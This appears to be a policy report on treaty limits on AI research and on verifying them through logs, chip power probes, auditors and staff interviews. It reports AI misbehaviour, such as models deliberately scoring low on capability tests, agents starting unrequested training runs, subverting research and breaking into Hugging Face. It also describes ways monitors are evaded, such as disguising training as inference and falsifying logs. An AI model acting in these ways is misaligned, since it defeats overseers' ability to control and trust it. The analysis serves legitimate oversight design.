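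In its definitions, *Article II* presumes that a developer who exceeds the training limits without the agency's authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. This unusual presumption means that nobody has to prove what a laboratory intended. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable presumption, and one tied to quantities of particular germs might have shortened a few of its disputes. The presumption could be unfair to a company that exceeded the limits by mistake, so the clause should at least allow a quick correction.

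Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. They also accept that the agreement creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. Their case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand might still favour a limit on the very largest training runs, but would be unlikely to want to make it illegal to teach a training method.

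The draft restricts teaching, funding, publishing and hosting banned research. A note to *Article VIII* cites *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which the American government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether banning such information violates the right to free speech. An American court could well have to decide that question about an AI paper.

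Two thirds of the treaty's executive council would have to approve any exemption, such as one for safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medical technology. If the council's only members at first were the United States and China, each could veto the other's exemptions.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a halt needs both kinds of limit because progress comes from computing, data and algorithms, and restricting one still lets the others advance. Scher's explicitly speculative estimate is that criminalising the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of the earlier level, depending on whether people expect violators to get caught. A government that secretly ordered the work would have little to fear from its own courts.

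### How a limit ends

Setting a numerical limit on compute does not determine how long the limit should last. Finke takes a compute limit like MIRI's as given, rather than proposing different restrictions, and asks how China and the members of NATO would get out of it if they had signed it. The accompanying survey covers earlier treaties ranging from naval limits to the Paris Agreement, and none of them specifies a condition under which its purpose has been fulfilled and the whole treaty lapses.

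Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which states could safely relax the limit. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the states could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This at least gives the phrase "until it can be done safely" a body to interpret it and a deadline. A date is easy to verify, but reaching it does not show that relaxing the limit is safe, and laboratories that expected the limit to lapse could spend the last year preparing to race.

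A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. The short notice brings back part of the problem with decrees. A government that could not authorise a larger run under the treaty could give notice, citing extraordinary circumstances, and start the run four months later. The withdrawal would be public, though, so its rivals could prepare.

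### Caps on the share of computing

A treaty could slow AI progress rather than halt it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sets out several ways to do this in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The group wrote them for American law but considers them broadly suitable for an international agreement.

One proposal limits capability research by reserving most of a company's computing for other work. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable. A treaty could say, "No developer shall devote more than 5% of its computing in any month to improving the capabilities of AI models." AI agents could do all the work within that 5%, whether or not anyone approved it.

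Computing used to develop AI is hard to separate from computing used to serve customers. A company could sell its model to a friendly firm, have that firm generate training data, and buy the data, which would make development look like customer service. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data generated through customers' use of their models.

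Safety research is even harder to separate, since most projects improve both safety and capability. The proposed solution would make companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that labeled capability research as safety research would then pay for the computing and give the benefit to its competitors. This incentive works less well between states, because a government might let a rival see some of its research if this allowed its own laboratory to do five times as much.

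A fixed percentage limit also becomes weaker as companies buy more chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory whose computing doubles every six months and which normally uses half of it for capability research. In the model, the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing devoted to it, so cutting the share from 50% to 5% would slow research to about a third of its former speed. But after 20 months the laboratory would have ten times as much computing, and 5% of that would equal the amount it originally used for research. A treaty would have to lower the percentage over time or limit total computing as well.

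### Waiting periods

Keeping the newest models out of the cycle would also slow it. Under the AI Futures Project's version, companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. The researcher's agents could keep improving the training recipe every night, as long as they ran on an older model.

The effect of a nine-month wait would depend on how fast AI was improving. If progress were slow, a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as the latest one and the rule would slow research very little, but if models were improving explosively, the old one would be far behind. A sceptic who does not expect an explosion can therefore accept the rule more easily than a fixed cap. The wait would also give society time to adapt to a model before it started to speed up research, and would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage the training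 of its successor.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, endorsed a shorter version. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation, but rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14. Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait over time. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next large training run from November to January to improve its safeguards.

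These waiting periods would probably delay superintelligence only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because the laboratory keeps using its previous AI model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. The dates in any such forecast are highly uncertain, but this explanation does not depend on them. Amodei's earlier essay argued for slowing down because an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a 60-day wait would add much less time than that.

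Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14-day wait. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of a runaway cycle from a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The criticism is fair if the purpose is to buy time for safety research, but two weeks of testing might still expose a serious flaw before the model begins work on its successor.

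Anthropic's promise also shows how much a waiting clause depends on its wording. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Read literally, this does not cover the use of a partly trained version before training ends. "Aimed at" also brings back the purpose test, since a team could use the new model for safety research and then find that the results improved capabilities too.

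A treaty could say, "No AI model shall carry out or assist AI research until 90 days after its developer has completed its training." This covers the half-trained version and needs no test of purpose, though it would also delay safety research. The drafter would still have to decide how to treat updates to older models. Restarting the waiting period after every update would deprive a company of its research agents for 90 days whenever it fixed a security flaw in them, but never restarting it would let the company keep improving a model after its wait had ended. A reasonable compromise would restart the waiting period once the updates since the last wait had together used more than a set amount of computing.

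An agent built on a model that was old enough could train a successor without permission and still comply with a waiting period. The successor could not legally do any research for 90 days, which would at least interrupt the cycle.

Slowing down could even raise the risk. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. The first grows with every month of use, while the second depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. A slower laboratory spends more months with each dangerous model, so the delay reduces the overall risk only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime, and nobody has measured how productive that research is. Across Gan's simulated cases, the effect of a lag ranged from raising the chance of catastrophe by 12 points to lowering it by 36. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, so they are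 more useful for identifying what determines a waiting period's effect than for predicting that effect. They do suggest that a treaty should pair a waiting period with some duty to use the time for safety research.

### Ceilings on capability

A limit on what models can do would address the danger most directly. One version would let laboratories sell their most capable models but not use them in their own research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing AI research only with models below a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A stricter version would prohibit developers from creating any model above a set level of research skill: "No developer shall train a model that can complete more than half of the tasks in Annex A without human help."

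Both wordings permit any amount of automation by weaker models, and neither depends on who requested the work. Both also require an upper bound on a model's ability. Testing cannot establish that bound, for the same reason it cannot show that a model lacks a skill. A score can also change after training ends. If a model scores 40% in March and 60% in September with new tools, the developer has broken a limit between those scores without training anything.

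The developer or the model may also deliberately aim for a low score. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks, to see whether hidden skill appears, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to fail. These checks would make cheating harder, but they cannot rule out hidden skill that a better test would find. Finke considers capability limits attractive in principle, but notes that nobody has defined capability levels in a way that would withstand gaming.

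Scher lists preventing the development of AI systems capable of AI research among the measures that could support a halt. A drafter could pursue this without testing models by restricting their training data. For example, a rule might cap code at 5% of the data. Inspectors could measure that share, and a model trained on little code would probably be worse at writing training software. But 5% of a 20-trillion-word dataset is a trillion words of code, which might be enough for a model to learn to program well. The developer could also train the model to program later through trial and error. A rule strict enough to work would remove the coding ability that many customers pay for, making it one of the most expensive limits in this section.

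A capability ceiling makes more sense as a trigger for other measures than as a ban, because a trigger relies only on high scores, which prove that a model has the skill. A treaty could require inspections, a longer waiting period or a lower compute limit once a model reached a given score. Negotiators could set that score well below the level that worried them.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, for instance by requiring each company to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors. This would reward a company for using safer methods, not just slower ones. But the estimate would be only as objective as the assessors' opinions, and the United States and China would have to agree on the assessors.

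### Limits on the degree of automation

A treaty could also try to keep people involved by capping automation directly, with a clause such as "AI systems shall carry out no more than half of a developer's AI research." But half of the research could mean half the code, half the working hours or half the important decisions. If it meant half the code, a laboratory where AI already writes most of the code would need people to write code that they now delegate, while agents could still choose every experiment.

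*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including test results, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and counts of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. Several would be easy to report, but all of them can change for reasons unrelated to danger.

| Metric | Why it might indicate automation | How a treaty limit on it could go wrong |
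|---|---|---|
| Computing as a share of research spending | Companies are replacing staff with chips | Higher salaries lower the share without changing the research |
| Number of AI researchers | Fewer people are doing the work | A company can hire people who have little to do |
| Distribution of computing | More of it goes to running agents internally | The company decides how to classify each job |
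| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | AI systems influence which models the company trains and releases | The answers come from surveys of the company's own staff |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | The work needs more oversight | A company that looks harder finds more incidents |

For example, a laboratory that spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff has a computing share of 90%. If it doubles everyone's pay, the share falls to 82%, although the agents do the same work as before. The pay rise would bring the laboratory into compliance with a treaty that capped the share at 85%.

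None of the metrics comes with a threshold. Chan and colleagues want the data to find out whether automation is dangerous. Automation could speed up safety research more than capability research, or do the opposite. AI systems could make more mistakes than people, or produce records that are easier to audit. Until someone knows how a metric relates to harm, a limit of 60% is no more defensible than one of 80%. Chan and colleagues also stress that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics work best together. For instance, rising AI involvement in major decisions is more worrying if defects in AI-written work are rising too.

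This makes the metrics better suited to a reporting duty than to a cap. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. They suggest starting with all the measures in the table except the number of researchers. A treaty could require the same reports and allow questions or an inspection after an unexplained jump. Reporting would also give negotiators several years of data before they had to agree on a cap.

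One of the 14 metrics could become a rule straight away because it does not need a number. It is a list of the actions that a company's AI systems may take and the level of human approval each requires. A treaty could require the list to say that no agent may start a training run above a stated size unless a named person has approved it. This rule depends on approval again, so a willing government could still have someone approve the run, but an inspector could compare the list with the permissions that the cluster's software grants.

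## Checking compliance at declared laboratories and data centres

A declared site is a laboratory or data centre that a state has reported to the treaty's verification body and opened to agreed checks. Inspectors there must check whether the declared work matches the state's description, and whether the same chips also do undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. A laboratory could describe its main training run accurately and leave out a smaller one.

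Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including twelve for declared organisations and five for declared chips. Scher was considering an outright ban on some research, but most of the methods would also suit a treaty that permits authorised research. A few, such as monitoring chip factories, matter only if the treaty restricts research on chips.

### Signed approvals

Suppose the treaty requires a named officer to approve each large training run in advance, and an inspector asks about a run that began on 3 March. The laboratory produces a form dated 27 February with the officer's digital signature. The signature proves that someone with the officer's key signed that text, but not that the officer understood the form, that the form describes the run that took place, or that anyone signed it in February. After the inspector asked, a ministry could have ordered the officer to sign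 a backdated form, and the signature would still be genuine.

Tamper-evident logging lets an inspector detect backdated entries. The software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each entry and includes it in the next entry, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The laboratory could recompute the whole chain after making a change, so the inspector has to collect the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps every evening. If the laboratory later inserts a form into February's entries, the chain will no longer match the fingerprint that the inspector collected on 28 February. Collecting fingerprints exposes almost no secrets, because nobody can read the log from them.

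A more open alternative is to register research plans with the verification body before the work starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Scher points out that registration also makes it harder to call a violation an accident. But the body, which rival governments would help to run, would hold a list of each laboratory's best ideas.

Neither method ensures that an entry is true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent falsify its record as it worked. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had altered the records after the software wrote them.

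An approval must also cover the specific action taken. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of a permission for that recipient and attachment. If the server's records are complete, the firm's claim is false under its own policy.

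For AI research, the permission would state the limits set in the approval, such as the purpose and computing budget. The cluster's scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips, would not start a training run unless a permission covered it.

Proving a violation is much easier than proving compliance. If the list of permissions is complete, one run without a permission proves a violation. To show that every run had a permission, the inspector also needs a complete list of runs that does not rely on the laboratory alone. Zhao proves formally that if a violation could leave every independent record unchanged, no sound rule can conclude from the records that there was none.

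Within a company, another department can often keep the independent record. Between states this may not help, because one government could control the laboratory, the permission server and the data centre. The independent record would then have to come from equipment that the inspectors own or have examined. The basic methods for signing and chaining records are old, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors access to facility records. However, no treaty body collects such records from AI laboratories.

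### Logs of what agents did

An agent's log records what it did, which may differ from what it was permitted to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that logs include an agent's inputs, tool use, results and reasoning, including plans it rejected. With such a log, an inspector could trace a run back through the agents that delegated the work and see whether a person had asked for it.

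The agents' own software usually writes the log, which is a serious weakness. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software. Some logs were incomplete even without any attempt to deceive. One widely used framework dropped tool requests from its records in 19 of 28 runs, with no sign in the records that they were missing.

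Careful reading misses many altered records. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, the AI reader that raised the fewest false alarms detected 49% of the changes, and panels of three people detected 37%. Comparing each record with a second one, kept outside the agent's software, worked far better. The second record listed the messages between that software and the model. In one set of tests, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no alarm on 84 unaltered ones. The agents worked on coding tasks for at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well the comparison would work for a project lasting months.

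*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the full task, the intermediate reasoning and any data the agent retrieved. A foreign inspector who read it would see the laboratory's research, including which ideas had failed. The host would probably insist that logs stay on site, where software could search them and give inspectors only the answers to agreed questions, such as a yes or no on whether any run started without a permission.

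### Training code

Scher ranks code review by AI systems first on the list of twelve for declared organisations, and recordkeeping tenth. Training code shows which methods a laboratory is using, so it is good evidence of whether the laboratory is complying with a rule about research topics. It also helps inspectors check compliance with a compute limit. A common estimate of the FLOP in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. Code that trains a model of 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore implies about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just above the level at which MIRI's draft requires a report.

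The inspector still has to confirm that the laboratory ran the code it submitted. One method is to rerun randomly chosen segments of the training and check whether the results match. This requires a cluster that both governments trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could supply and secure the chips while the host controls what information leaves the building.

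Few laboratories would let a foreign expert read their training code. An AI reviewer could read it on site and report only possible violations. Both governments would have to trust the reviewer, though, and inspectors would need proof that it had checked all the relevant code. Companies already use AI tools to find bugs and security flaws in code, but nobody has adapted these tools for a treaty inspection that a rival state could rely on.

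### The text that models read and write

Inspectors could also use a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories, to look for AI research in all of a model's inputs and outputs. This works best at a data centre that is supposed to serve only ordinary customers. At a laboratory where agents do authorised AI research, the classifier would flag most of the work and could not separate the parts somebody had requested from the rest.

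Records of a model's work could help inspectors enforce a waiting period between the end of its training and its use in AI research. If the rule requires 90 days, a laboratory breaks it by using a model to debug training code 20 days after the model's training ended. The inspector would have to know which model produced the recorded text. One approach is to take a fingerprint of the model's parameters on the day its training ends, and later rerun a sample of the recorded work to see whether the same model could have produced it.

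Many companies already run classifiers to catch misuse. Scher thinks that extending them to detect AI research would be fairly easy, but that proving to an outsider that they check everything would be hard. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's published figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most settings but not all. The text these classifiers read may include customers' private conversations, so this check is among the most intrusive unless software does all the reading and the text never leaves the site.

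### Measurements of chip use

A chip's built-in sensors report its power use and temperature, but the operator's software reads them and could supply false figures. An inspector could instead use their own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload, five seconds at a time. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered.

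Training is recognisable from the current a chip draws. In each training step, the model processes some data, the software works out how each parameter should change, and then it changes them. Inference involves only the first of these. Changing the parameters mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's current dips briefly in a distinctive way.

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. Their improved detector caught three of these at least 99% of the time, even when the particular disguise was absent from its training data. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would hold back even a developer who escaped detection.

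The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns what the current looks like during declared work and raises an alarm at anything else, so nobody has to anticipate every way of disguising undeclared work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is an impressive result from one chip and a small model, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time.

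An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared, and that work could be a weather simulation. Inspectors also have to witness the recording of the declared work, since a corrupted recording can stop the monitor from detecting anything without any outward sign. Kimpson recommends occasionally running known training to confirm that the monitor still reacts.

A power meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulates this approach and finds that training draws power in a regular rhythm that inference lacks, though the combined power use of many inference requests can mask it. Kimpson reports that a tracker could still find hidden training in these simulations. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a real data centre with a hostile operator.

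Measurements also support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre lists every job, inspectors check a sample, and the host shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. If inspectors cannot account for 5% of the work of 10,000 H100 chips, 500 chips could be doing something else. In a month at their full rated speed, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the largest training run that MIRI's draft allows. Even if the unexplained share were much smaller than 5%, it would be enough to hide a small unrequested run.

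Another option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry text to and from customers but not the much larger volume of data that groups would have to exchange to train a model together. To check these limits, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code.

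Power measurements reveal less than logs or code, but they still carry some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical signals to reconstruct the design and parameters of neural networks. The host would therefore want to examine the probes and keep the raw recordings on site.

### Whose idea was the experiment?

Training is a physical process with known steps, so inspectors can detect it with a probe without knowing the laboratory's plans. They cannot use the probe to tell whether a person or an AI agent thought of an idea, because running the same code draws the same current either way.

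Suppose a researcher asks an agent for ways to make training more stable, and picks six of the forty it suggests. The agent then combines two of the six, adds a new change, and gets the best result of the night. The researcher can reasonably call this their experiment, although according to the log, the agent designed it. Even a perfect log would not establish whose experiment it was if the researcher had found the original problem in a summary that another agent wrote.

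Scher says that classifying chip activity could help to enforce a ban on new training, but that most realistic restrictions on research would be harder to enforce. A cap on the share of research done by AI systems would be especially hard, because inspectors would have to divide the credit for thousands of experiments between people and AI. Rather than making legality depend on who had the idea, a drafter should make it depend on whether a valid permission existed before the run started, because inspectors can check that in records.

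### Resident auditors and staff interviews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI laboratories have only begun to try something similar. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that would have been very hard to spot without inside knowledge.

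In July and August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. During METR's later 11-week assessment at Anthropic, a check of how much computing the company devoted to safety dropped out of the plan midway, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A treaty that capped the share of computing used for capability research would depend on this kind of check.

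The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, escorts and a waiting period before an evaluator may work for a competitor. These measures would help against a careless or ambitious evaluator, but they would not stop a foreign government from asking its own auditors what they had seen.

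International nuclear inspections are a more realistic model. Inspectors visit agreed points within a facility, the host may send an escort, and a state can reject individual inspectors. With this much access, an inspector of AI facilities could count chips, collect the log's fingerprint, witness the recording of declared work and watch the scheduler block an unauthorised run. The inspector could do all of this without reading the laboratory's code, which a comprehension audit would require.

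Interviews need no new technology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at a facility. An inspector could ask several people separately who requested a particular run and compare their answers. An agreed list of questions would protect most secrets. A false story is harder to maintain in a large team, and Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a small run may have no human witness, and as agents take over more of the work, there will be fewer people to interview.

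Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This is easy to arrange and might deter a company that usually obeys the law, but it would do little against a government that could choose who signs.

### Which evidence suits which rule

The ratings below are rough, and they assume that the host cooperates and the equipment works.

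| Evidence | Approval | Human understanding | Compute | Waiting period | Research topic | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed approvals | Good, with an independent list of runs | Little | Little | Little | Little | None |
| Agent logs | Some | Some | Little | Some | Good | Little |
| Training code | None | None | Some | None | Good | Little |
| Classified text | Little | None | None | Some | Some | Little |
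| Chip measurements | Some, by revealing unlisted runs | None | Good for large runs | Little | None | None |
| Resident auditors | Some | Good, with full access | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Staff interviews | Some | Some | Little | Some | Some | Little |

The rules on approval and compute are the easiest to check because inspectors can compare signed permissions with chip measurements. If the probes detect a large training run without permission, the inspector can ask about that run. The rule on human understanding is the hardest to check because no sensor can measure understanding, so someone has to question the staff.

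Capability is the hardest to check, because a low test score does not prove that a model lacks a skill. Scher more modestly suggests looking for improvements that the declared work cannot explain. If a laboratory reports no new training but its model suddenly becomes much better at research, inspectors have reason to investigate, though not proof of a violation.

### False alarms

Violations are likely to be rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent work. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory's agents complete 5 million sessions, 10 of which violate the treaty. A detector that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions would flag about 9 violations and 5,000 innocent sessions.

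| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 9 |
| Innocent | 4,999,990 | About 5,000 |

Only about one flag in 557 is a real violation. Nobody could tell a laboratory with ten violations from one with none by counting flags, because the total would typically vary by about 70 between batches of sessions by chance alone.

If anything, the example is too small. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. This implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so the example's 5 million would be less than a day's volume. People at the company review about 50 flagged transcripts a week, after AI systems have filtered and summarised them. At that pace, reviewing the example's 5,009 flags would take almost two years.

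If each flag took an hour to investigate, clearing 5,009 in a week would require about 140 people working 35 hours each. Clearing Anthropic's 100,000 would require nearly 2,900 people. Chip sensors could also produce too many alarms to investigate. If every chip set off one false alarm in 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

A second test can reduce the work. Suppose it also catches 90% of violations but flags only 1% of the innocent sessions it receives. About 8 violations and 50 false alarms would remain, so roughly one flag in seven would be real, and two people could investigate all the flagged sessions in a week. This calculation assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently, but two AI monitors trained in similar ways may well make the same ones.

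Investigators must also act quickly to stop a run rather than just document it. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An inspector who learned of it at the next monthly visit would have been too late to stop it and could only have investigated what happened.

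### From an alarm to a dispute

In the example, a laboratory that kept every rule would still produce about 5,000 flags. If the treaty treated a flag as evidence of a violation, a government that wanted to leave the treaty could cite thousands of them. A government that had cheated could also use the false alarms to claim that the nine real violations were false alarms too. Kimpson compares an alarm with an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a breach. An AI treaty should adopt this rule explicitly.

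The host's staff could explain most flags fastest, since they know the work, but they could also dismiss real violations. Inspectors should therefore re-examine a random sample of flags. If the host wrongly dismissed all nine violations in the example, a sample of 500 flags would have a 61% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 1,000 an 87% chance, though the inspectors would still have to recognise it as a violation.

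Planted violations would show how well the whole process works. Pistillo and colleagues propose inserting known flaws into agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens. The AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI have been tested in a similar way, but no one has published such a test of the people who review the monitors' flags. Two rival governments could run these tests jointly, so that they could argue about a measured detection rate instead of each other's assurances.

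Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses to flags that remain unexplained. The inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the team or cluster involved, and then request more intrusive access. In an extreme case, they could demand that the host switch off some of its chips during the investigation. A standing commission of technical experts from both sides could handle the early steps before ministers make public accusations.

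The treaty should set a deadline for answering a request for clarification and make refusal itself a violation, because inspectors can easily prove that a government did not answer, even if they can never prove who started a suspicious run.

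## Detecting undeclared research

Inspectors at a declared laboratory can compare what its chips are doing with what it is permitted to do, but a government that wants to hide a project will put it somewhere else. Undeclared AI research could come from a state running a secret programme or from an AI system training a successor without its operators' knowledge.

### A secret programme and an unrequested run

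Suppose a defence ministry moves 50 researchers and a thousand chips into an unmarked building and has agents there develop a stronger model. People direct the work and a minister has approved it, so a clause that bans only self-improvement without human approval permits it, even in secret. The programme breaks the treaty only if the treaty also limits computing or research topics, or requires states to declare every site where agents do AI research. A duty to declare is the simplest addition. Hiding the site would then be a violation, so whoever finds the building would only have to show that agents were doing AI research there, not who approved it or how far it got.

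When an agent starts a run that nobody requested, its government has good reason to look for the run.

| | Secret state programme | Unrequested run |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows about it | Officials, researchers, some suppliers | Possibly nobody |
| Where the chips are | At a hidden site | Probably at a known laboratory, or rented |
| What the home government wants | To keep it hidden | To find it |
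| Whether that government would tell other states | No | Perhaps |

Satellites do not help detect a run that an AI agent starts unasked on a laboratory's own cluster. The laboratory's logs and chip measurements offer the best chance of finding it, since whistleblowers cannot report a run that no one has noticed. Scher considers three likely violators (covert state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics). All three are run by people, so methods designed to catch them may miss an agent acting alone.

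A government that wants to find such a run may still not want to disclose it, because a rival could call it a violation, demand access to the laboratory, or learn how capable the country's AI agents have become. The company may also want to keep it secret for fear of losing customers or its licence. In 1986 the Soviet government had good reason to contain the Chernobyl disaster, but it did not announce the accident until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Later that year, states adopted a convention that requires its parties to notify other states of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

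Governments also have reasons to disclose such a run. If a copy of the successor has left the laboratory, the government may need other countries' help to find it. And if a rival discovers the run first, the government's silence will look like a cover for a secret programme. A treaty could strengthen the incentive to disclose by making the run illegal in all cases but not holding a state in breach if it reports the run within, say, 72 hours. To stop governments from passing off secret programmes as accidents, the treaty would also require the state to shut the successor down and let inspectors examine what happened.

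### How little computing a new idea needs

A secret programme is easier to hide if it needs few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the main training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments reported in the original paper and the combined speed of the chips used. About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP.

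The two halves contain different innovations. Eighteen of the 36 used less than 10²¹ FLOP, but nine of those used a negligible amount, mostly because they sped up the same arithmetic and could be tested without a full training run. Some of the nine still required a large cluster. One, a method of splitting training across many chips, took few operations but needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s. Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 innovations, of which 13 fall below eight H100s. By the figures in the paper's appendix, only ten of the 36 clearly stayed below both limits, including the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models.

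An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, eight chips reach 10²¹ FLOP in about four days. That run would use a tenth of the compute at which MIRI's draft agreement would start monitoring, and half as many chips as the draft allows outside monitored sites. Barnett's totals also cover all the experiments in a paper, while the draft's threshold applies to each run, so a project well above 10²² FLOP could still consist of runs that nobody has to report. A team working at this scale would break the draft's limits on research topics, but it would not have to hide its chips, and no inspector would be monitoring its work.

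These figures may understate what a secret laboratory would use. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, most of the later work that confirmed an idea on bigger models, and everything that companies keep secret. On the other hand, the figures may be too high because the original researchers had little reason to save computing power, which a team with eight chips would need to do.

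Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the FLOP used also grew about 2.5-fold a year. All eight innovations dated 2024 used more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven used more than 10²². If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10²⁴ FLOP, on hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Barnett's conclusion that caps on computing alone would not dramatically slow new ideas is therefore better supported for the past decade than for the next.

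### Whether small experiments are enough

Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied ideas that had succeeded, removing well-known improvements from a small model to measure how much each had contributed. They could account for less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency, while an earlier estimate had put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

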